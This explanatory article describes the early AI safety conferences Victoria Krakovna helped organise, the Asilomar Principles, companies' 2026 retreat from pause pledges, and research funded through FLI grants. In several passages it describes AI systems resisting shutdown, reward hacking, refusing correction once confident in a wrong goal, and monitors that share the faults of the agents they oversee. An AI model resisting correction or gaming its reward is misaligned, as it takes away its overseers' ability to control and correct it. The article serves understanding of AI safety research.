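# Victoria Krakovna on the 2015 Puerto Rico and 2017 Asilomar AI Safety Conferences

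## Krakovna, the two conferences and what she wrote about them

Victoria Krakovna (also Viktoriya or Vika) is an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. AI safety is research and policy work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing the wrong goal. At two early FLI conferences, leading AI researchers discussed the risks of their field. The first was in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, and the second, larger one was at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Krakovna helped organise both and spoke at the second.

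### Her route into the field

Krakovna studied mathematics, statistics and computer science before starting a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. During those years, according to *Victoria Krakovna*, a first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), she got involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning and the far future, many of whom met through the website LessWrong. Her involvement convinced her that AI safety mattered, which led her to FLI.

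The institute launched in May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported the event about a week later. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, studies risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start both organisations. FLI's other founders, besides Krakovna, were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran the institute at first and saw their job as outreach more than research. One project on their list that spring was to bring AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make the subject more mainstream. The Puerto Rico conference took place about seven months after the launch.

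Krakovna met machine learning researchers by organising FLI events, and she credits the experience with moving her thesis towards their field. She ended up working on interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. After her doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team, where she was working by the time of the Asilomar conference. On LessWrong, she still lists her job as research scientist at DeepMind. Her recent work there includes testing whether Google's Gemini models scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. She has been frank about how speculative long-term work felt in the early years: "What I'm doing could be very important or it could be absolutely useless."

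### The worry in 2014, and why most researchers kept away from it

The AI systems of 2014 did narrow tasks, such as sorting photographs or ranking search results, and people had little fear of them. People working on AI safety, most of them outside mainstream machine learning, were thinking about systems that might come later.

In rough outline, they argued that researchers might one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Because AI research is one of those tasks, an AGI could improve its own design, the improved version could do the same, and this recursive self-improvement might end in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The statistician I. J. Good had described this possibility in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". The system would still be pursuing whatever goal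 its designers had given it. Human values are hard to write down, so the goal would probably leave something out, and a very capable system could achieve it in ways that nobody wanted. The system would also have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not reach its goal while switched off. People can correct a weak system that goes wrong in this way, but it was an open question whether they could correct a superintelligent one.

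Most machine learning researchers wanted nothing to do with AI safety. Early promises of human-level machines had failed, funding and interest had fallen during the AI winters, and researchers had regained respectability by solving narrow, well-defined problems. Talk of superintelligence sounded like a return to the old promises, and it could look bad on a young researcher's record. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of the second conference, retells a story from one of the talks about a postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else. The story is second-hand and the people in it are unnamed, but the talk, which was about "breaking the taboo", was among the best received of the conference, so the audience presumably recognised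 the situation.

The sceptics also had a serious argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) recounts that he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri at a symposium in December 2015. (NIPS, now NeurIPS, is the largest annual machine learning conference.) He argued that even the best forecasters cannot see more than five years ahead, so longer-range predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, answered that complete uncertainty past five years means you cannot rule out general AI in twenty either. Shanahan's logic holds, though it does not settle how much effort a bare possibility deserves. Ng granted that someone should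 be working on long-term safety, but he didn't want to do it himself.

Other critics thought the attention belonged elsewhere. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) describes a complaint she often heard in the machine learning community, that superintelligence distracts from the real problems of today, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs or data privacy. The complaint depends on a division that runs through everything she wrote about the two conferences. Near-term safety deals with the problems of existing systems, such as bias and security, while long-term safety deals with the problems of much more capable future systems. The division is not sharp, and Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, deliberately ignored it in the scheme she used for a 2019 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The scheme's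 "specification" category, which covers defining what a system is for, included both fairness, a typical near-term concern, and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by a route its designers did not intend. One of the workshop's main goals was to bring the two research communities together.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's review of the year, about 80 people attended, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and ethicists. The stated aim was to find research directions that would help people get the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls.

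The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The scientific organising committee had eleven members, including all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who together wrote the standard AI textbook. Those names mattered because the subject had a reputation problem and they were AI researchers, the group the organisers hoped to win over. Krakovna was one of seven local organisers, and the programme does not list her as a speaker or panellist. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the money and organisational support.

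Saturday morning had four overview talks, covering law, economics, how and when people might build human-level AI, and the long-term future of AI. After that, each session lasted three hours, with a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel. On Saturday afternoon, economists discussed the effect of AI on jobs. On Sunday morning, speakers discussed whether and how human-level AI would happen. The organisers expressly left questions about machine goals and ethics until four o'clock that day, when the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks. The panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind, the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had worked on the problem for years. Monday morning's session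 covered liability law. The organisers remarked that car makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

The schedule also set aside more than two hours after lunch on both full days for "free play" and small-group sessions on the beach. This may have been the most useful part of the schedule, since the event was meant to introduce people who normally avoided each other. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (July 2015) mentions continuing conversations with DeepMind and with Vicarious, a startup whose founders had both been in San Juan, and two collaborative grants from FLI's new research programme. The conference also produced an open letter and a list of research priorities.

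### Asilomar, January 2017

The second meeting, "Beneficial AI 2017", was structured differently from the first because of the FLI grants. It consisted of two consecutive events at the Asilomar conference grounds on the Californian coast, where geneticists had met in 1975 to agree on safety limits for recombinant DNA research. According to the schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), FLI's grant recipients presented their results at a two-day workshop on 4 and 5 January. The main conference lasted two and a half days, opening with a reception on the evening of the 5th and ending at lunchtime on Sunday the 8th.

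The workshop was the more technical of the two. Its four half-days covered how AI systems could learn human values; verification and safe self-modification; control and the handling of uncertainty; and governance, ethics and education. Talks by grant recipients alternated with panels, some of which addressed speculative questions directly. One panel debated whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. Another, a "red team" that included Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

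FLI kept the themes of 2015 for the main conference and reused one of the titles, slightly altered, as "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" More than 150 people attended, about twice the number in San Juan, counting those in FLI's group photograph and those it lists as missing from the picture. Slate Star Codex's author, who protested to the organisers that he was unqualified to attend, shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. Most participants were American or European, and according to Slate Star Codex they realised during the discussions of an AI arms race that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

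All seven members of the scientific committee had also served on the one for Puerto Rico. Krakovna was again a local organiser, one of nine, but this time she also appeared on stage. On Friday 6 January she spoke in the opening session, "Progress since Puerto Rico 2015", between the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The next afternoon she sat on a panel about the technical research agenda with Amodei, Legg, Nate Soares of MIRI, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and FLI's Richard Mallah. The conference's best-known product is the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 principles for AI research and development.

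### What participants could repeat

FLI made neither meeting fully open, and its rules largely explain why the written record is thin. No journalists attended the Puerto Rico conference, and FLI did not announce it until it was over. FLI invoked the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not reveal who said it. FLI's wording was stricter and barred participants from sharing any talk or statement without the speaker's permission. Most speakers agreed to release their slides, and files accompany 13 of the 17 talks in the programme. There is no comparable record of the panels or the beach sessions.

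Asilomar had a policy called the "FrieNDA", apparently a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). FLI again published only what speakers approved, but Conn expected that to be almost everything. The schedule links to video of nearly every talk and panel at the main conference, including Krakovna's. The workshop schedule links to slides for most of the talks but to no recordings of the panels. The policy also discouraged attendees from writing detailed accounts of who said what, so that people could speak without worrying about how others would report them. Slate Star Codex's author kept to general impressions for that reason.

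As an organiser, Krakovna had even more reason to be discreet. Her published remarks on the two meetings describe projects that researchers had agreed to make public and give her own overall judgements. She does not report the arguments that attendees made in the discussions.

### What Krakovna left on record

The most detailed document is a set of slides from January 2017, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), which summarises the grant recipients' projects in a line or two each. The slides cover the workshop of 4 and 5 January and hardly touch the larger conference that followed, although the title is easily misread as referring to the conference. They are almost certainly the slides for her talk on the 6th, in which case the workshop's last session had ended only fifteen hours before that morning's talks began.

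The main source for her opinion of the conferences is the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018*, dated 21 December 2017, in which she and other staff members and volunteers look back on the year. Her remarks take up a few short paragraphs and are the only place where she compares Puerto Rico with Asilomar.

Krakovna's reports from machine learning conferences supplement these two sources, and they are useful because she wrote them at intervals and for a technical audience. They include the NIPS report of 27 December 2015; *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), dated 28 December, nine days before her Asilomar talk; and *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* (Krakovna, 2017), dated 1 May. FLI's copies of the NIPS 2016 and ICLR 2017 reports carry a note that they first appeared elsewhere, most likely on Deep Safety, her personal blog.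 She also wrote a report on NIPS 2017, which MIRI (2018) quoted in its January newsletter.

No Deep Safety post devoted to Puerto Rico or Asilomar has been confirmed. Her author page at the Future of Life Institute lists nothing between 28 December 2016 and 1 May 2017, when an Asilomar report would have been due, but it also omits her NIPS 2015 report, so the gap is only weak evidence that she didn't write one. Her LessWrong posts from September 2018 to April 2024 include nothing on either conference. Her account of the two conferences therefore comes from the Asilomar slides and the December 2017 podcast, and her reports on other conferences are evidence of what she was seeing in the field at the time.

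## What the attendees agreed on: the 2015 open letter and the Asilomar Principles

Each conference led to a text that other people could sign afterwards. These texts are the best evidence of what the attendees agreed on, because the wording is public and does not depend on anyone's memory of a closed meeting. They are much weaker evidence of what any one signer believed, because people sign a text for its main point while disliking parts of it, and signing takes very little effort.

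### The 2015 open letter

The open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs and makes one recommendation. Its signers wanted more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that the systems do what we want them to do, and they said researchers could start immediately. They did not ask for regulation or slower AI development, and the letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

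That restraint helps explain the range of signers. Stephen Hawking, Musk, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind signed. So did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, although both doubted that superintelligence was a pressing danger. The letter had more than 8,000 signatures within about a year, and FLI now counts 11,251. The letter shows that leading researchers had recently come to accept safety as a proper subject for their field, but a signer could hold almost any view about the long-term risks.

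### The four kinds of research

A longer document accompanied the letter, drafted with input from the attendees. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered economics, law and ethics before turning to computer science, where they divided the work into verification, validity, security and control. (They thank about twenty people by name for contributions and feedback. Krakovna is not one of them.)

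Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification. Their example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers checked it mathematically against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify than ordinary software because a robot's designer knows only part of the environment in which it will operate, while a programmer knows the machine on which a program will run.

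Validity concerns whether the specification was right. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have specified a clean floor. Russell and colleagues describe a proof as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The vacuum cleaner fails because ψ is wrong. A system can also fail because φ is false, as when engineers prove that a car will stop in time on a dry road but the road is icy.

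Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system. The document mentions Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a server's memory, as the kind of flaw that better verification could make rarer. Control is about what people can do once a faulty system is running. Automated vehicles are the test case, because engineers have to design a safe way to hand driving back to a person.

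The second half, on long-term research, uses the same four headings. Under verification, the difficulty is with systems that rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. A program that had to prove its successor trustworthy before replacing itself could therefore be unable to do so if the successor used the same kind of reasoning. Under control, the proposed research is on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction.

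Russell and colleagues defend this half by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes without thinking a fire is likely, and in the same way a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in long-term safety. They also recall that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Like Shanahan's reply to Ng, their argument is a good case for doing something, but it justifies only a modest investment, which was all that most of the signers had in mind.

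### Musk's gift and the grants

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research of this kind. FLI held an open competition for grants, and nearly 300 teams applied. That July it announced 37 winning projects, worth about $7 million in total, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The winners' results made up the programme of the 2017 workshop at Asilomar.

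The applications may be better evidence of a change in the field than the signatures, since a research proposal takes weeks to write. But researchers also go where there is funding, and some of the 300 applicants presumably relabelled work they were already doing.

### How FLI drafted the 23 Principles

At the second conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the attendees to agree on more than the need for research. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. Before the meeting, the organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage it. They condensed the list by looking for overlap, surveyed the attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.

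At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They proposed some new principles, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

The procedure gathered more opinions than go into most such lists. It also favoured bland wording, because when several versions of a sentence compete under a 90% rule, the one that the fewest people object to has the advantage, and that version often requires the least.

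### What a signer commits to

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles under three headings. "Research Issues" (1 to 5) covers the goal and funding of research, links with policymakers, research culture and race avoidance. "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18) includes safety, transparency, privacy, shared prosperity and human control, and ends with a call to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23) covers the possibility of far more capable systems. Nearly all the principles use "should", while the firmer "must" appears in only three, two of them in the more speculative long-term group.

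Under Race Avoidance (5), signers agree that teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Despite the title, teams may still race if they don't skimp on safety, and signers don't promise to slow down or stop.

Under Capability Caution (19), people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. Someone who signs it cannot consistently say with confidence that machines will never match people, but they do not have to think that such machines are likely or near.

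Under Principle 21, catastrophic and existential risks need planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is probability multiplied by severity, and the principle gives no probability, so signers must use their own estimates. Suppose one signer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in a million. If they agree on how severe the catastrophe would be, the principle implies that the first should want ten thousand times as much effort as the second.

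Recursive Self-Improvement (22) requires strict safety and control measures for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Signers therefore accept that people may build such systems, but the principle does not define the required measures. The word "designed" leaves another gap, because a company could build a general-purpose model, find that it was good at AI research, and use it to develop the next model without having designed a self-improving system.

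### What a 90% vote can prove

By the end of January 2017, CSER (2017) was describing the Principles as "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars". They had agreed on each principle separately, which can be very different from agreeing on the list as a whole.

If 100 people vote on 23 principles and each principle needs 90 votes, all 23 can pass even though no voter accepts the whole list. For example, if the voters were divided into ten groups of ten, the first group could reject principles 1 and 2, the second 3 and 4, and so on, until the tenth rejected 19 and 20. Those twenty principles would each pass with exactly 90 votes, and the other three would pass unanimously.

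The same totals are also consistent with much more agreement. If the same ten people had objected every time, the other ninety would have accepted everything. If each voter had an independent 10% chance of rejecting each principle, about nine voters in a hundred would accept all 23, because 0.9 to the power of 23 is roughly 0.09. FLI would have needed a threshold of 96 votes out of 100 to guarantee that even one voter accepted the full list, because four objections to each of the 23 principles make only 92, fewer than the number of voters.

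FLI reported only that every principle had at least 90% support. Agreement could have been anywhere from nearly unanimous to every attendee having serious objections to a couple of the principles.

Signing the finished list was a separate step, and signers put their names to the whole list. By an early count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people had signed. The total has since risen to 5,720, about half as many as signed the 2015 open letter.

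Some signers had complaints. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had also signed the 2015 letter, and in 1994 he and Etzioni had warned that society would reject autonomous software agents without a credible way to make them safe. He told FLI that he agreed with Capability Caution as a scientist, but that it bothered him because it seemed to him to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought that idea distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. The principle contains no such claim about timing, but his reading is understandable because the next four principles are about profound change, existential risk, self-improvement and superintelligence.

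### Criticism, and the reply that this was a start

Weld objects to the Principles' emphasis. A more damaging objection is that they are too vague to break and that nobody would enforce them. Terms such as "strict", "commensurate" and, in the principle on safety, "where applicable and feasible" leave developers to decide what is required. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made this case about the dozens of such lists that had appeared by 2019 in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*, published that year. Medical ethics also rests on broad principles, he argued, but doctors have a duty to their patients, long-established professional norms, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish them. AI developers had little of this, and he warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement.

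The drafters were also a narrow group. FLI chose the guests, most of whom were American or European, and wrote the first draft. This matters most for the last principle, which says that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and all of humanity, because hardly anyone at Asilomar could speak for most of the world's people.

FLI presented the list as the start of a conversation. It published signers' comments, including Weld's, "to start the discussion", and followed them with articles on individual principles and fifteen full interviews. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of vagueness, since a text meant to open a debate does not need to be as precise as a statute. It is harder to reconcile with FLI's later description of the Principles as among the "most influential sets of AI governance principles", because influential principles should have a visible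 effect on how companies behave.

### Race avoidance, nine years on

The 2017 Asilomar Principles only set conditions on who superintelligence should benefit, and FLI no longer thinks that wording is enough. In 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed.

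The most systematic evidence on company behaviour is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for existential safety was a D+.

According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. This is the finding that bears most directly on race avoidance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". FLI is a campaigner with a stake in that conclusion, and one of the seven graders, Stuart Russell,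 helped to organise both conferences. But the weakened pledges are a matter of record, independent of the grades.

The companies say that stopping alone would not help. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every offer depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge it.

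The conditions are reasonable in one respect, because a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals who may be less careful, and the danger remains. When every company reasons this way, none of them stops. The Race Avoidance principle was supposed to address this problem, but its instruction to "actively cooperate" includes no way to bring cooperation about. The companies can say, with some justification, that they are willing to cooperate. But they have also relaxed their own standards while they wait, which is close to what the principle was meant to prevent.

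### Self-improvement becomes a business plan

In 2017, panels debated recursive self-improvement. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November 2026. AI writes more than three-quarters of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Kavukcuoglu promised to maintain human oversight.

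Whether Asilomar principle 22 applies here depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, had used a stricter one in August, 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Sekhon said that true recursive self-improvement means a model that independently redesigns its whole architecture and develops new models. He said that current technology was far from this, and described using AI to design parts of other models as a precursor. He also called self-improvement the core investment case for the industry's spending. By his definition, the systems that principle 22 describes do not exist yet, but companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of building them.

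Human oversight is the kind of measure the principle calls for, and the Index credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to misalignment and to the use of models inside the company. But the reviewers also found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and a control measure is hard to call strict if executives under commercial pressure can overrule it.

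Anthropic has faced the sharper attack. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control yet "races to build it first", and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 1,000 by 24 November.

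The signers include Tegmark and Aguirre, who founded FLI with Krakovna and two others, and Nate Soares, who sat on the technical panel at Asilomar with Krakovna and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, also signed, so the signers are no more united about AI in general than those of the 2015 letter were. But they agreed to accuse a named company, which commits them to more than any of the Asilomar Principles did.

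An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, saying it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially and by making companies compete on safety. The Index lends this some support, because Anthropic led five of its six categories. But the same reviewers told Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, and its leading grade was only a C+, which suggests that competition has not yet raised standards very high. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which the Asilomar attendees had been willing to accept under strict control.

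## The research Krakovna reported from the Asilomar workshop

The Asilomar Principles include safety and human control as goals for AI systems, but not methods for achieving them. The researchers with FLI grants were working on such methods. Krakovna's slides list 16 of these researchers under four headings: value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy.

Conn's schedule lists 25 grant recipients as speakers at the workshop, so Krakovna left out nine. She was speaking for the organisation that had chosen the projects, in a session about progress, and one of her slides reads "Good news: Awesome people working on these problems right now!" Her summary is good evidence of what FLI funded and what the researchers presented. It can't show whether the work succeeded, because it includes no results or failures. Readers have to look for those in the researchers'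 own slides and papers, some of which are less positive.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour, feedback or judgements, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The usual starting point is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the reward function that best explains observed behaviour.

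Stuart Russell's version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. A machine that watches someone make coffee should therefore learn to get coffee for that person, not for itself. The person benefits from teaching the machine, perhaps by exaggerating a step that would be easy to miss if done efficiently. The machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because corrections give it information about the reward function. This depends on the machine having a roughly correct model of how people's actions relate to what they want. With a bad model, it can become confident in the wrong goal and then have little reason to accept correction.

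Owain Evans, then at Oxford, worked on that model. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) objected that people also make consistent mistakes because they give in to temptation, forget things and plan only a few steps ahead. One of his examples is a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit.

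An invented case shows what goes wrong. Someone firmly prefers salad to cake at lunch, but takes cake on impulse three days in ten. Let d be the strength of the preference for salad, with zero meaning indifference. A common model of noisy choice is

P(salad) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The learner observes salad on 70% of days and estimates d as ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A firm preference, say d = 3, would have produced salad on about 95% of days, so the learner infers a mild preference when the person's is firm. More data won't correct this, since a thousand lunches in the same proportion would give the same estimate with greater confidence. If the person gave in to impulse on six days in ten, the estimate would be about −0.41, and the learner would infer that the person prefers cake.

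Evans's remedy was to include the bias in the model. Suppose the person chooses cake on impulse on a fraction q of days, so that P(salad) = (1 − q) / (1 + e^(−d)). With q = 0.2, the same 70% gives d = ln 7, or about 1.95, and as q approaches 0.3, d grows without limit. The learner cannot determine both q and d from the lunches alone and needs other evidence, such as the person taking a longer route to avoid the cake counter.

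Evans reported that the standard method can be "arbitrarily mistaken" on simple problems of procrastination and temptation, while a modified method can recover the true preferences. Recovering them depends on the researcher modelling the right bias, and nobody has a complete list of human biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, also compared the model's inferences with people's. According to the Future of Life Institute, people spontaneously explained others' choices by false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and inferred much the same preferences as the model. The model therefore captures how people infer one another's preferences, which is encouraging, although those inferences can be wrong.

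Krakovna's line on Evans omits a separate part of his talk, in which he proposed that a person watch a learning system, block any catastrophic action before it happens and penalise the system heavily. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, would learn from the blocked actions and eventually take over from the person. The unsolved problems Evans listed were efficiency, since the person may have to watch for a very long time, and robust generalisation, since the classifier must recognise disasters unlike any the person blocked.

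Paul Christiano also addressed the demand on human attention. Krakovna wrote that he would reduce it with semi-supervised learning, which learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. His slides, *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), listed this among the open problems, but their main idea was a bootstrapping process. An expert trains a weak agent. The expert and the agent then work together and take longer over each decision, so that they decide better than the agent could alone. They use those decisions to train a stronger agent, then repeat the process.

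Small errors could build up from round to round. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving the expert's intentions, fifty rounds would preserve them only about 60% of the time. Christiano himself listed as unsolved the requirement that the expert and agent together outperform the agent alone "while remaining aligned". He also wanted the result to be nearly as efficient as an ordinary system, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. The Race Avoidance principle reflects much the same worry.

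### Building morality in

Three projects tried to address ethics more directly. Francesca Rossi (2017), in *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, proposed to write basic ethical laws as constraints, add rules for particular contexts in order of priority, and use a separate program to resolve conflicts. A self-driving car would discard every manoeuvre that broke a basic law and rank the rest. Her team wanted principles close enough to working code for manufacturers to adopt. People can inspect written rules before a car uses them, which is much harder with learned values. But somebody has to foresee the situations the rules must cover, and in an unavoidable crash every manoeuvre may break a basic law.

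In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), Vincent Conitzer's group proposed learning moral rules from examples. People judge a set of moral dilemmas, researchers describe each dilemma by its relevant features, and a program learns to predict the judgements. For allocating donated kidneys, the features would include how urgently a patient needs one and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Choosing the features is itself a moral decision. For instance, Conitzer and colleagues ask whether a large donation to medical research should count in a patient's favour.

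They acknowledge that people disagree about moral dilemmas, and that rewording a dilemma can change the answers. They suggest that combining many people's judgements might produce better morals than any individual has, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if the wording of a dilemma pushes most people the same way, combining their judgements preserves the error.

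Krakovna summed up Adrian Weller's project as the question of whether we can make human moral concepts more precise and consistent. His grant was for something more concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*, the $50,000 project would examine, among other things, a layer of AI agents that police other agents and report unusual or undesirable activity. One difficulty is that the policing agents may share the faults of the agents they watch.

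### Systems that change themselves

In her slides, Krakovna described robust self-modification as the problem of how an AI system can alter itself and keep its safety properties. Ramana Kumar's project approached this through mathematical proof. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) used Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect and reprogram one another. Their robot has two parts. A "suggester", which can be complicated and untrustworthy, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A short, trustworthy "verifier" checks the proof and uses the default if the check fails.

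When the robot builds a successor of the same design, it faces the Gödel problem that Russell and colleagues had raised. If both use the same proof system, the robot cannot in general reason from "my successor can prove this is safe" to "this is safe". One partial solution is a sequence of proof systems in which system 100 trusts system 99, system 99 trusts system 98, and so on, but the sequence eventually ends. Kumar's team chose another partial solution, model polymorphism, in which the parent robot proves an action safe for some number of further steps without fixing the number.

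Kumar and Fallenstein reported that a self-improving Botworld robot looked possible "but with more effort than anticipated". They estimated the work at four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools. One reason was that the suggester's proof had to contain a copy of Botworld. Two years later, Kumar told Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that the attempt had been a massive undertaking. His team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof would take. Even a finished proof would have covered one toy world with an exact definition of safety. Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs for real AI systems premature, because nobody had clearly specified what to prove.

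Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought demanding proof in advance was a mistake. He told the Future of Life Institute that designers cannot foresee every environment a system will operate in, so a proof from a controlled setting may not apply outside it. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) wanted systems to change themselves in small, additive steps, treat each change as tentative, rate it by experience and be able to reverse it.

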